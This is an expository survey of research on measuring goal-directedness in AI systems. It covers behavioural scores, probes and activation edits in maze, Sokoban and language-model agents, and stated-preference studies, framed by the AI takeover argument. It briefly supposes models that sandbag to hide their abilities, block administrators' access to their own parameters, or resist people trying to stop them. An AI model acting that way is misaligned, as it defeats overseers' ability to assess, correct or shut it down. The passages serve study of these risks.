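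A general version of the method deals with Shah's trick by giving complicated hypotheses less prior weight. Suppose the twitching creature makes 100 moves, each in one of four directions. A utility function that merely lists those moves takes 200 bits, so its prior weight is roughly 1 in 2²⁰⁰. The function predicts no better than a device hypothesis containing the same list, so it gives no reason to call the creature an agent.

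The verdict depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. When the triangle followed the walls, the device description did better, but none of the four goals considered was to stay near a wall. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and say that whether to call a system an agent depends on the observer's prior knowledge and on how efficiently the observer can use each kind of explanation. They also found a problem with letting device hypotheses include every possible program. Such a program can itself contain a planner and a goal, so the device description is never much longer than the agent description. One remedy they discuss is to penalise programs for running time as well as length.

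### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. This test doesn't compare the length of descriptions. The rock fails it because it would lie still whatever that led to, and the twitching creature presumably fails too.

In Levine's version of this test, someone connects a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat increases its output, which makes the room colder, so it increases its output again. An ordinary thermostat therefore isn't an agent under this change, but a controller that detected the temperature moving the wrong way and reversed its signal would be.

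Whether a trained network adapts when the effects of its actions change may depend on whether we count the training process as part of the system. Suppose someone swaps the effects of two keys in a video game. A network with fixed parameters might go on pressing the old key indefinitely, but with further training it would learn to press the other one. In the takeover argument, a system that adapts while it is running is more worrying, because it could adjust as people trying to stop it changed the effects of its actions.

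### How much a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) points out that Kenton and colleagues' method gives only a yes-or-no answer and requires someone to label parts of the model by hand first. It proposes a graded measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, which measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it chooses at random.

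To do this, they need to know what behaviour a utility function predicts. Assuming perfect choices would exclude clumsy agents, so they consider every level of competence. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, which avoids adding assumptions. For a single decision this gives

P(action) proportional to e^(β × expected utility of the action)

where β represents competence. If β is 0, the choice is random, and as β grows, the best action becomes more certain. The score is then

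average of [ln P(action taken) − ln(1 / number of options)]

using whichever β predicts the system best.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese on the left or the right with equal probability. The utility function is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Suppose the mouse turns towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best value of β is ln 3, or about 1.1, because it also predicts a 90% chance of turning towards the cheese. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices on this hypothesis is

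0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.33

A random guess gives each turn a probability of 0.5, and ln 0.5 is −0.69. The difference is about 0.37 *nats*, the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The same formula gives the other scores here.

| What the mouse does | Score for getting the cheese |
|---|---|
| Turns at random | 0 |
| Turns towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Turns towards the cheese 90% of the time | 0.37 |
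| Always turns towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Turns away from the cheese 90% of the time | 0.37 |
| Always turns right, wherever the cheese is | 0 |

The score measures evidence, which accumulates over repeated runs. If we initially thought the 90% mouse was equally likely to be responding to the cheese or turning at random, then after 20 runs the first hypothesis would typically be about 1,600 times as probable as the second. A mouse that reliably avoids the cheese scores as high as one that reliably finds it, because neither result is likely to happen by chance. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

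The mouse that always turns right shows how the measure handles Shah's problem. Its behaviour is perfectly predictable, but the cheese doesn't help predict it. If we scored the mouse on a utility function over its own movements instead, it would get the maximum of 0.69, as would any other predictable system. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against using a system's own actions as the target. For the same reason, they think measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would tell us little.

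A rock can still get a high score, depending on how someone models it. If its only option is to stay put, its score is 0, because ln 1 is 0. But if someone models it as able to stay, roll left or roll right, and takes its position as the target, it gets the highest possible score because it always "chooses" to stay. Kenton and colleagues' question is more useful here, since the rock wouldn't do anything different if staying put had other effects.

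MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure on a small grid with a cliff along the top, a goal in the corner and wind that sometimes blew the agent off course. When they made the agent choose more randomly, the score fell towards 0. When they enlarged the goal area, the score for reaching it also fell, even though the agent still chose perfectly, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When they searched over many utility functions instead of assuming one, the score stayed high as the goal area grew, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the area and so looked as if it were aiming at that part alone.

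One of their theorems bears on long-term goals. If a system can affect a later outcome only through some earlier state, it must score at least as high for goal-directedness towards the earlier state as towards the later outcome. So we can find evidence of a year-long plan without watching for a year. But we can't tell from the score whether the system wants the earlier state for its own sake or as a means. If an AI system scored highly for acquiring computing power, we would still have to find out what the computing power was for.

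The score also applies only to the situations tested. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in one early move that takes them to different parts of the environment. A high score also doesn't mean that a system is dangerous. A thermostat that always switched the heater on when the room was cold and off when it was warm would score 0.69 per decision for keeping the temperature right, the same as the perfect mouse.

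### Willingness and ability

A mouse with a poor sense of smell may try as hard as it can to reach cheese and still turn the right way only 60% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues' formula for goal-directedness gives the mouse a score of 0.02, barely above the score for random behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises this as a general problem for measuring goals by behaviour alone, since a system that consistently fails may have the goal but lack the ability.

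Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, whose co-authors include Shah, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

(actual result − random result) / (best result with its capabilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the system made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, and two random blocks would make a tower of 15 cm on average. If the model can measure well enough to reach 17 cm but builds towers of 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75. A model that measures badly and could reach only 16 cm scores 1 if it does reach 16 cm, so it counts as more goal-directed even though it is worse at the task.

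The hard part is finding out what a model could have done. Everitt and colleagues broke each task into parts and tested the parts separately. For the tower, they asked the model to estimate the height of a single block, letting it take any number of measurements, each with a random error. They recorded how far off its estimates were, then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder that made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks with the highest estimates. In other tasks, a model had to divide up to five blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Some versions also replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia.

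Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. None was fully goal-directed on every task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. The most common failing was putting too little effort into measuring. Every model took significantly fewer measurements when estimating heights was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking them.

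More capable models were not always more willing to use their abilities. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than other models when they also had to work out the arrangement. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and mostly kept that order in a further test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on the height task when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell far short of using its full ability.

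These models are now old, and Everitt and colleagues couldn't test the reasoning models of the time systematically because those models often made up the environment's replies. The results show that goal-directedness can differ from performance, but they don't show how goal-directed current systems are. They also concern only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to finish quickly or keep its answers short, which would give it a reason not to measure a block ten times. A model secretly pursuing some other aim might also score low.

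The method assumes that models try hard on the short tests. If a model held back there as well, the researchers would underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. A model that deliberately hid its abilities would therefore seem less capable than it was but fully committed to the task, and that is a worrying mistake to make about a system that might be dangerous.

### Missing cheese and other objections

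In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that such measurements can't be objective. They begin with awkward variations on MacDermott and colleagues' mouse example.

In one example, there is no cheese in the grid. Every route is then equally good for finding cheese, so we can't tell a mouse that is looking for it from one that is wandering at random. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so we can't tell whether it was trying to get there.

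MacDermott and colleagues' formula gives a score of 0 in both cases, because the utility doesn't depend on what the mouse does. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this for the missing cheese, but reply that 0 is also the highest possible score there, so every behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. They think the result in the black hole case depends on how we set up the model and what we mean by affecting the outcome. Still, these cases mostly show that we learn nothing from a badly chosen experiment. A hungry mouse in an empty grid may badly want cheese, and we can find out by adding some. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that such problems could easily be addressed, and that Everitt and colleagues' method could in theory deal with some of them.

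Their problem of *granularity* is harder. If a mouse reliably reaches the cheese, its goal might be that particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or not being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now or save it for later. For any goal that fits the behaviour, we can add a condition to get a more specific goal that fits equally well. Someone who wins a tennis match may have wanted to win, or to win within a certain time.

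Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a language model that tries to block administrators' access to its own parameters. It might be trying to block everyone or only people who intend to change the parameters, and it might stop once it finishes its current task. Many tests wouldn't distinguish between these possibilities. As with the maze of red doors, we can distinguish any two of them by changing the conditions, but we can't run every such test. This limits what we can learn from measurement, but it isn't a reason to think there is no goal to find. If we need to know whether the model will restore access after its task, we can test that without settling every finer distinction.

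Rajcic and Søgaard next put two mice in the grid, each of which can smell the cheese and has to decide where to go. If the mice share the cheese, either can be content for the other to find it, but if they compete, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. A mouse that sees the other walk away from the cheese has to work out whether the other has a poor sense of smell or is bluffing, and the other may be reasoning the same way about the first. MacDermott and colleagues' method assumes a single agent whose utility doesn't depend on anyone else's decisions. Game-theoretic methods can handle several agents, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

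This is a serious limitation for the takeover argument, which is about an AI system dealing with people who are trying to stop it and perhaps with other AI systems. An observer who saw the system hand over a resource would have to work out whether it didn't want the resource or was building trust. But goal-directedness can exist even if it is hard to compute, and Rajcic and Søgaard agree that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent. They take the failure as a sign that the models are inadequate.

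They also question whether a system must represent its goals internally. A mouse could learn to find cheese while representing only something yellow. They cite a study of mice whose brain cells tracked how far the animals had got through a task. This tracking could guide the mice to various outcomes without a separate representation of each one. That is a problem for attempts to find goals by probing a network's internal states, but less of a problem for the functional definition.

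Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively". A score measures how well someone's model of a system fits it, not a property of the system alone. They don't consider the measures fundamentally misguided, and could accept them as practical tools if researchers were open about their assumptions. They would prefer to put AI systems into realistic simulations and watch how the systems' behaviour develops, including how persistent they are. But judging persistence requires some idea of what the system is persisting at, so researchers would still have to choose how to describe it.

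### Whether relative means unreal

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency depends on a reference frame. They examine properties that others have considered essential to agency, including those in Barandiaran and his co-authors' definition, and argue that each depends on a frame too. They think any basic science of agency will have to take the frame into account, but they don't conclude that agency is an illusion.

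Speed is relative in a similar way. A train moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track is stationary relative to its passengers. Its speed relative to the track is still a fact, and it matters to someone standing on the track. Likewise, once a researcher has specified the options, the target and the conditions, there is a fact about how well the goal predicts the mouse's behaviour, and the researcher can get it wrong.

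The comparison with speed makes goal-directedness seem a little better defined than it is. Physicists have an exact rule for converting a speed from one frame to another, but researchers measuring goal-directedness have no such rule. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their score can change if someone records an outcome as yes or no instead of on a finer scale. Two laboratories could therefore report different scores for the same system without either making a mistake, which would make it harder for a regulator to set a limit.

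For the takeover argument, it helps to ask whether two descriptions of a system predict different behaviour. If they do, the right test will favour one of them, regardless of who observes it. If they predict the same behaviour in every situation, they also agree about whether the system would resist being switched off, so the choice between them makes no difference to how dangerous it is. In practice, however, the decisive test might be a real opportunity to take control, which nobody should offer. A simulated opportunity is safer, but its value depends on how closely it resembles the real thing, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge about simulations.

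In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle make a sociological version of the objection, arguing that agency is something people attribute to one another and to machines in particular social settings, not a quantity located in an AI model. They ask who treats a system as an agent and who benefits. A company might, for instance, avoid blame for what its product does by persuading the public that the product acted by itself. This is a good reason to be careful about saying that an AI system "decided" to do something. But whether a court would hold the company responsible is a separate question from what the system will do next.

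### Goals as an open problem in mathematics

Levine calls it an "old reflex" to say that software can't have goals and that the goal belongs only to the human operator. He thinks this is right for calculators and compilers but increasingly unhelpful for AI agents, because when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. He also thinks the reflex deserves an answer, in the form of definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to test whether an AI system has any. He regards this work as unfinished.

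Researchers don't agree on what kind of mathematical object a goal is. In economics it is usually a utility function. Levine compares this with an approach from theoretical neuroscience, where a goal is a probability distribution over what the agent would like to observe. Suppose an animal's goal gives a probability of 99% to being warm and 1% to being cold. The "surprise" of an observation is minus the logarithm of its probability, which is 0.01 for being warm and 4.6 for being cold. An animal that acts to reduce its expected surprise will look for somewhere warm. Levine shows that minimising expected surprise is equivalent to maximising a utility function made from the logarithms of these probabilities. The neuroscientific approach also gives learning about the world a separate value, whereas in the economic approach information is useful only for getting something else.

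Both approaches also need an account of what the agent believes, which makes it harder to infer goals from behaviour. Levine's example of a dangerous belief is a pizza drone whose map labels a highway as the delivery address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. Someone who saw only the delivery might think the drone wanted to put pizzas on highways.

If we already know the goal, we can recover the beliefs. Levine illustrates this with an agent that chooses between two treatments, A and B. A hidden condition determines which one works, and the experimenter controls the probability α that the condition favours A. To put invented numbers on it, suppose the agent cares only about cures and switches from B to A when α passes 1/3. At that point it must consider them equally good:

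(cure rate of A) × 1/3 = (cure rate of B) × 2/3

So it must believe that when A works, it cures twice as many patients as B. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt generalised this inference into a theorem. Suppose an agent with a known utility function responds nearly optimally to a large enough range of changes in its environment. Then in almost all cases of the kind they consider, its choices reveal an approximately correct model of the causes that affect its utility, and the approximation improves as the choices get closer to optimal.

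But suppose we don't know the goal. The agent might instead believe the treatments are equally effective and value a cure by A twice as much because the hospital makes more money from it. It would still switch at 1/3. Levine notes that without further assumptions, behaviour alone can't determine both the goal and the beliefs even in principle, because many combinations of the two lead to the same choices.

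Both agents would act the same way in this experiment, but they might act differently if they saw new evidence about the cure rates. A researcher could therefore learn more by changing what the agent knows, as long as they can be confident about how the evidence affects its beliefs.

Levine poses a more modest problem for mathematicians. The theorem assumes that a researcher can learn the agent's exact probability of choosing each action and ask as many questions as necessary. In practice, each experiment shows only one action, so Levine asks how many experiments it would take to recover the agent's model of its environment to a given accuracy. The problem still takes the agent's utility function as known, so solving it would not by itself show what an unfamiliar system is trying to achieve.

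## What has been found inside trained networks

When a neural network's behaviour leaves its goal unclear, researchers can look inside the network, because they can record every number it computes. Opponents of goal realism claim that a trained network contains many habits but no goal, and researchers can test this claim too.

### What would count as an internal goal

The delivery robot with a stored destination is an easy case, since overwriting the destination sends it somewhere else by whatever route is open. Similarly, a state inside a trained network functions as a goal if it represents an outcome the network hasn't yet reached, and if changing only that state makes the network steer towards the new outcome. An edit that only makes the network make mistakes doesn't count, because damage to almost any part of a network can change what it does.

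A network could contain a lot of information about its surroundings, or plan ahead, without having a lasting goal of its own. The table uses the example of a taxi driver to distinguish four things researchers might find.

| What researchers might find | In the taxi driver | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A world model | Knowing which streets connect | Whether she uses this knowledge to choose a route |
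| Planning | Comparing routes before setting off | Where the destination comes from |
| A represented target | The address the passenger gave | Whether it matters to her after the trip |
| A lasting goal | Wanting to earn a living, on every trip | What she would do to achieve it |

The takeover argument needs something like the last row.

Researchers usually read a network's internal states by training a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the network's activations and predicts something from them, such as the network's next move. Activations are the numbers the network computes between input and output. A probe might compute the answer itself, even if the activations don't already represent it. To guard against this, researchers keep the probe simple and compare it with one given only the network's input.

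A more serious objection is that the network may contain the information without using it. The noise of an engine reveals how fast a car is going, but muffling the noise won't slow the car down. A more accurate probe can't answer this objection, but an intervention can. Researchers change the activations to encode something different and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match. They should also try random changes of the same size, in case any disturbance would have had that effect.

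### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known early evidence came from behaviour alone. Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described the agent that learned to go right instead of collecting a coin in the video game CoinRun. When they placed the coin at random after training, the agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. They called this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. If the agent had died or got stuck, they would have counted that as a capability failure instead.

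An agent that runs through a level will touch some coins by accident. To allow for this, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also estimates how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. The real agent missed the coin less often than this estimate implies, so the coin may have had some influence on it. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the training, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. Small changes in the coin's position during training were enough to prevent the mistake. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were.

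These results concern only the agent's behaviour, so they don't show whether it had an internal goal of reaching the end. A rule such as "run right and jump over whatever is in the way" could produce the same behaviour.

### Moving the cheese inside a maze-solver

Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues had also trained networks to find cheese in mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of them. During this network's training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

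Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between heading for the cheese and taking another route. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They could predict the network's choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, including how far the cheese was from the square where the routes divided. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps. If the network were only weighing the length of the journey, the straight-line distance shouldn't have made this extra difference, because the network can't walk through walls. So it seems that being close to the cheese triggered the network's pursuit of it.

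About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called *channels*. In 11 of these channels, the high values followed the position of the cheese. To check whether the network used this information, Mini and colleagues replaced the values in the 11 channels with values from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the dividing square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly affect behaviour through the position of the cheese, though they also carry some other information.

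They then tried a much smaller edit, setting one of the 32,768 activations at that stage to a high value, as though there were cheese at the corresponding place in the maze. The network often went there instead of to the real cheese. It had no further training and still had to find its way through the maze, so the edit comes close to overwriting the delivery robot's destination.

The edit gave them only partial control, however. Mini and colleagues calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gave to each step of the direct route to a chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. For a ten-step route, those averages would give a 1.3% or 2.6% chance of arriving without a wasted move. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways they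 didn't find.

Mini and colleagues may also have changed what the network perceived rather than its goal. If someone persuades a hungry man that there is a bakery round the corner, he will change course because he has a new belief, but his goal is still to find food. They calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, while adding it didn't make the network any more likely to seek cheese. So they found a representation of the place the network heads for, but not what makes it head for cheese.

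These findings partly support both sides of the argument about goal realism. The network goes to the cheese when it is near and otherwise heads for a corner, which fits Belrose and Pope's reductionism. But it will also navigate to a new place when researchers move the target in its activations, and a fixed list of reflexes describes that behaviour poorly. The evidence suggests that the network does not have one lasting goal. Mini and colleagues conclude that it has several and that the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

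### Planning in a box-pushing puzzle

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. A box in a corner may be stuck for good, so the player has to think ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned to play on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. Its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a search procedure. It repeats its internal computation three times before each move, and earlier researchers had noticed that such networks play better with more time to compute. That improvement might have come from planning or from complicated habits.

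Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them guide what it does. They guessed that this network's plan would resemble a board of arrows, each showing which way the network would next push a box off that square, with no arrow on squares that no box would leave again. They also looked for a similar set of arrows for the character's own movements. Probes given the network's activations predicted both sets of arrows far better than probes given only the board.

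The arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one example, the network began with an obvious route, which turned out to be blocked, and replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the network stand still for five moves before starting, the arrows became better predictions of what it then did. In other tests, they made walls appear or disappear during play, and the network changed its plan.

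To find out whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues designed 200 levels in which the character could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which a box could do the same. The network normally takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on that route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, depending on which of its three layers they edited.

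| Layer edited | Character's route, probe's pattern | Character's route, random pattern | Box's route, probe's pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns also sent the network the long way quite often, so a change of route alone wouldn't prove much. But the probe's patterns sent it that way much more often, especially in the last layer. The arrows also emerged at about the stage of training when the network began to benefit from extra time.

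This is strong evidence against the claim that training produces only habits. Hubinger and colleagues had argued that a network might learn to search without anyone writing a search procedure for it, and this one did. Its design may have helped, because its activations have the same layout as the board and it repeats its computation. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a more ordinary type of network and in an agent playing a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

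The experiment is better evidence about plans than about goals. The edits changed the route, but an attempt still counted as a success only if the network put every box on a target. Nobody looked for a state that would make it put the boxes somewhere else. There may be no such separate state, just as a satnav picks fast routes because of its program and not because of the address someone types in. The network had also trained on only one kind of puzzle, so the experiment couldn't show whether its aim would persist across tasks.

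### What success at many goals implies

A planner needs to predict what its actions will lead to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to make such predictions, however it was built.

The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. Each action has a fixed probability P of leading from one state to another. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching a state, doing several things in order, or doing either of two things. The depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence the agent can handle. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent.

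The proof uses the agent's choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose that pressing a button starts a machine 70% of the time. For each number k, we let the agent aim for either "the machine starts at most k times in ten presses" or "the machine starts more than k times". A good agent will choose "more than k" for every k up to 6, and "at most k" from 7 upwards. We can infer from the switch at 7 that the probability is about 70%, without pressing the button ourselves.

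The probabilities that a researcher recovers in this way differ from the true ones by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P and δ are both 0.5, the largest possible error is 0.32 for a depth of 11, 0.10 for a depth of 101, and 0.03 for a depth of 1,001. So even an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one must have an accurate model if it can maintain that rate on very long sequences. But nobody can recover any of these probabilities from the choices of an agent that aims only at the immediate result of its next action.

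Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

This makes it hard to maintain that a very versatile agent has only habits that carry no knowledge of the world. But the theorem concerns information in the agent's choices, not a particular state inside it. We could draw a street map by asking a taxi driver enough questions about which of two trips she would rather attempt, but this wouldn't show that she consults a map when she drives. Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that the agent uses its model to plan. The term "world model" is also loose. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*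 (2026) observes that people apply it to many kinds of model, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. The 2025 proof doesn't cover agents that see only part of their surroundings, which *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses.

The theorem also cannot show that an agent has a goal of its own, because Richens and colleagues define an agent as something that receives a goal and acts on it. A system could have an excellent world model and no aims, which is roughly what Bengio hopes to build. The theorem does suggest that if companies train systems to do a wide range of long tasks, those systems will learn a great deal about how to bring about outcomes. They could use this knowledge for a bad goal as easily as for a good one.

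### Reading a language model's map

The maze and Sokoban networks each learned one game by trial and error. A language model learns mostly from text, and users give it a new task with every prompt. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a study from February 2026, examines GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. In each prompt, the model received a text grid of walls and open squares and had to choose one move along the shortest route to a goal square.

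The model made an optimal move 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids, but only 78.7% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Reflecting the grid, rotating it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just favouring one direction. When it made a bad move, it might not have been aiming for the goal, or it might have had a faulty map of the grid, like Levine's pizza drone. The researchers tried to tell which by decoding the model's map.

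Their main probe correctly identified the contents of about 70% of the squares. It usually placed the goal and the model's own position within about two squares of their true locations, but it decoded walls imprecisely. The researchers then worked out which moves would have been best if the decoded map had been correct. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They infer that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

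The model could also have a more precise map than the probe decoded. Its moves matched the real grid better than the decoded map in nearly every condition. When a move was wrong on the decoded map, it was right on the real grid in 87% of cases for the smallest grids and 61% for the largest. The model must therefore have used information that the probe missed. The researchers got a better match by considering up to ten possible positions for the goal and for the model, but this also gives any move more chances to count as correct.

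They also trained a probe to predict the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time just before the model's written reasoning and 66.5% just after, compared with 25% for guessing. Using activations from before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The activations contain some information about later moves, but most of what the probe recovered was about the next one. The study also cites other research that found signs of planning in ordinary text, including work by Lindsey and colleagues in 2025, in which language models selected later words before writing the ones in between.

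The interventions were less successful. The researchers took pairs of 7-by-7 grids with either the goal or the model in a different position, so that the best moves differed. They copied activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. Copying from a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, whereas copying from all the layers always did. When both grids had the same best move, copying left the model's move unchanged in all 144 attempts, so the procedure wasn't simply disrupting the model.

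Copying all the layers, though, is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, because it replaces everything the model has computed about one grid with what it computed about another. So the study doesn't identify a particular state that represents the goal and redirects the model. The researchers suggest that the information is spread across layers, which would explain why a probe can read it in one layer but editing that layer has no effect. They regard the causal link as an open question.

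### When a search finds nothing

The model may still have an internal goal despite the 456 failed edits, since the researchers tested only three layers, each individually, and may have edited too little at a time. Rajcic and Søgaard have a more general reason to doubt that anyone will find goals by looking inside networks. Two networks might seek cheese through completely different internal mechanisms, and one network might have several ways of doing it. A probe that works on one system may therefore miss the same goal in another.

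Rajcic and Søgaard ran an experiment on up to 1,000 small networks, each of which had learned one of two tasks. They trained classifiers to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned, but the classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

However, these networks only sorted points into two groups, which doesn't involve steering towards an outcome. The classifiers also saw only a network's parameters, not its activations while it was running. Someone who reads a chess program's code won't learn which piece it is about to capture, but might find out by inspecting the computer's memory during a game. Researchers read this sort of temporary information in the maze and Sokoban networks, then confirmed its role by changing it. The differences in internal means that Rajcic and Søgaard point out are still a practical problem. Richens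 and colleagues also note that researchers may have to retrain a probe when either the network or its environment changes.

The language-model study found one possible sign of an aim that didn't come from the user's task. In some grids, the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its bad moves took it towards the key. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

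The prompt may also have caused the attraction to keys, because it explained at length how keys and doors work. And only about 3% of the model's moves in these grids were worse than the best available. Even if the attraction came from training, it could be a habit that appears only when there is a key. To show that a model has one lasting goal, researchers would have to find a state that persists across different prompts and tasks, then show that altering it redirects the model in all of them. Consistent answers about its preferences wouldn't be enough, because the model might give them without any such state guiding its actions.

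## What the behaviour of recent AI agents shows

A company that uses an AI agent usually has to judge the agent's goals by its behaviour, because nobody has a reliable way to read them from its activations. An agent that causes harm may not be steering towards anything harmful, as was the case with Knight Capital's trading software. It may be pursuing its assigned task while ignoring the limits on it. Or it may have a lasting aim of its own, which it would pursue whatever task it had. The takeover argument is strongest if AI systems have lasting aims, although a system without them could still be dangerous if it ignored the limits on a long and ambitious task.

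### Whether models have consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for lasting values in language models' stated preferences. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, usually ten times per question, and repeated each question with the options reversed.

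They fitted a utility function that allows for some inconsistency. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the chance that a model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. If the two averages are equal, the chance is 50%. If x's average is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the chance is 84%.

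This function described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. The largest had them among fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, whereas a model that answered at random would have them among a quarter, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are circular.

Consistency of this kind is easy to achieve, though. A program that always chose the alphabetically first option would never have circular preferences, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues have better evidence from tests that this program would fail. For example, larger models valued a lottery at close to the probability-weighted average value of its prizes. They did something similar when they weren't told the probabilities. For instance, they valued a Democratic win in the 2028 US presidential election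 at roughly the average for the individual candidates.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models valued some situations according to how likely they were to lead to good results. The pattern was much weaker when they substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. They take this as evidence that models value some things as means to others. But a model might also value hard work because its training data contains so much praise for hard work.

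Finally, they asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This connects the forced choices to the models' answers to open questions, but the models still didn't have to act on those answers.

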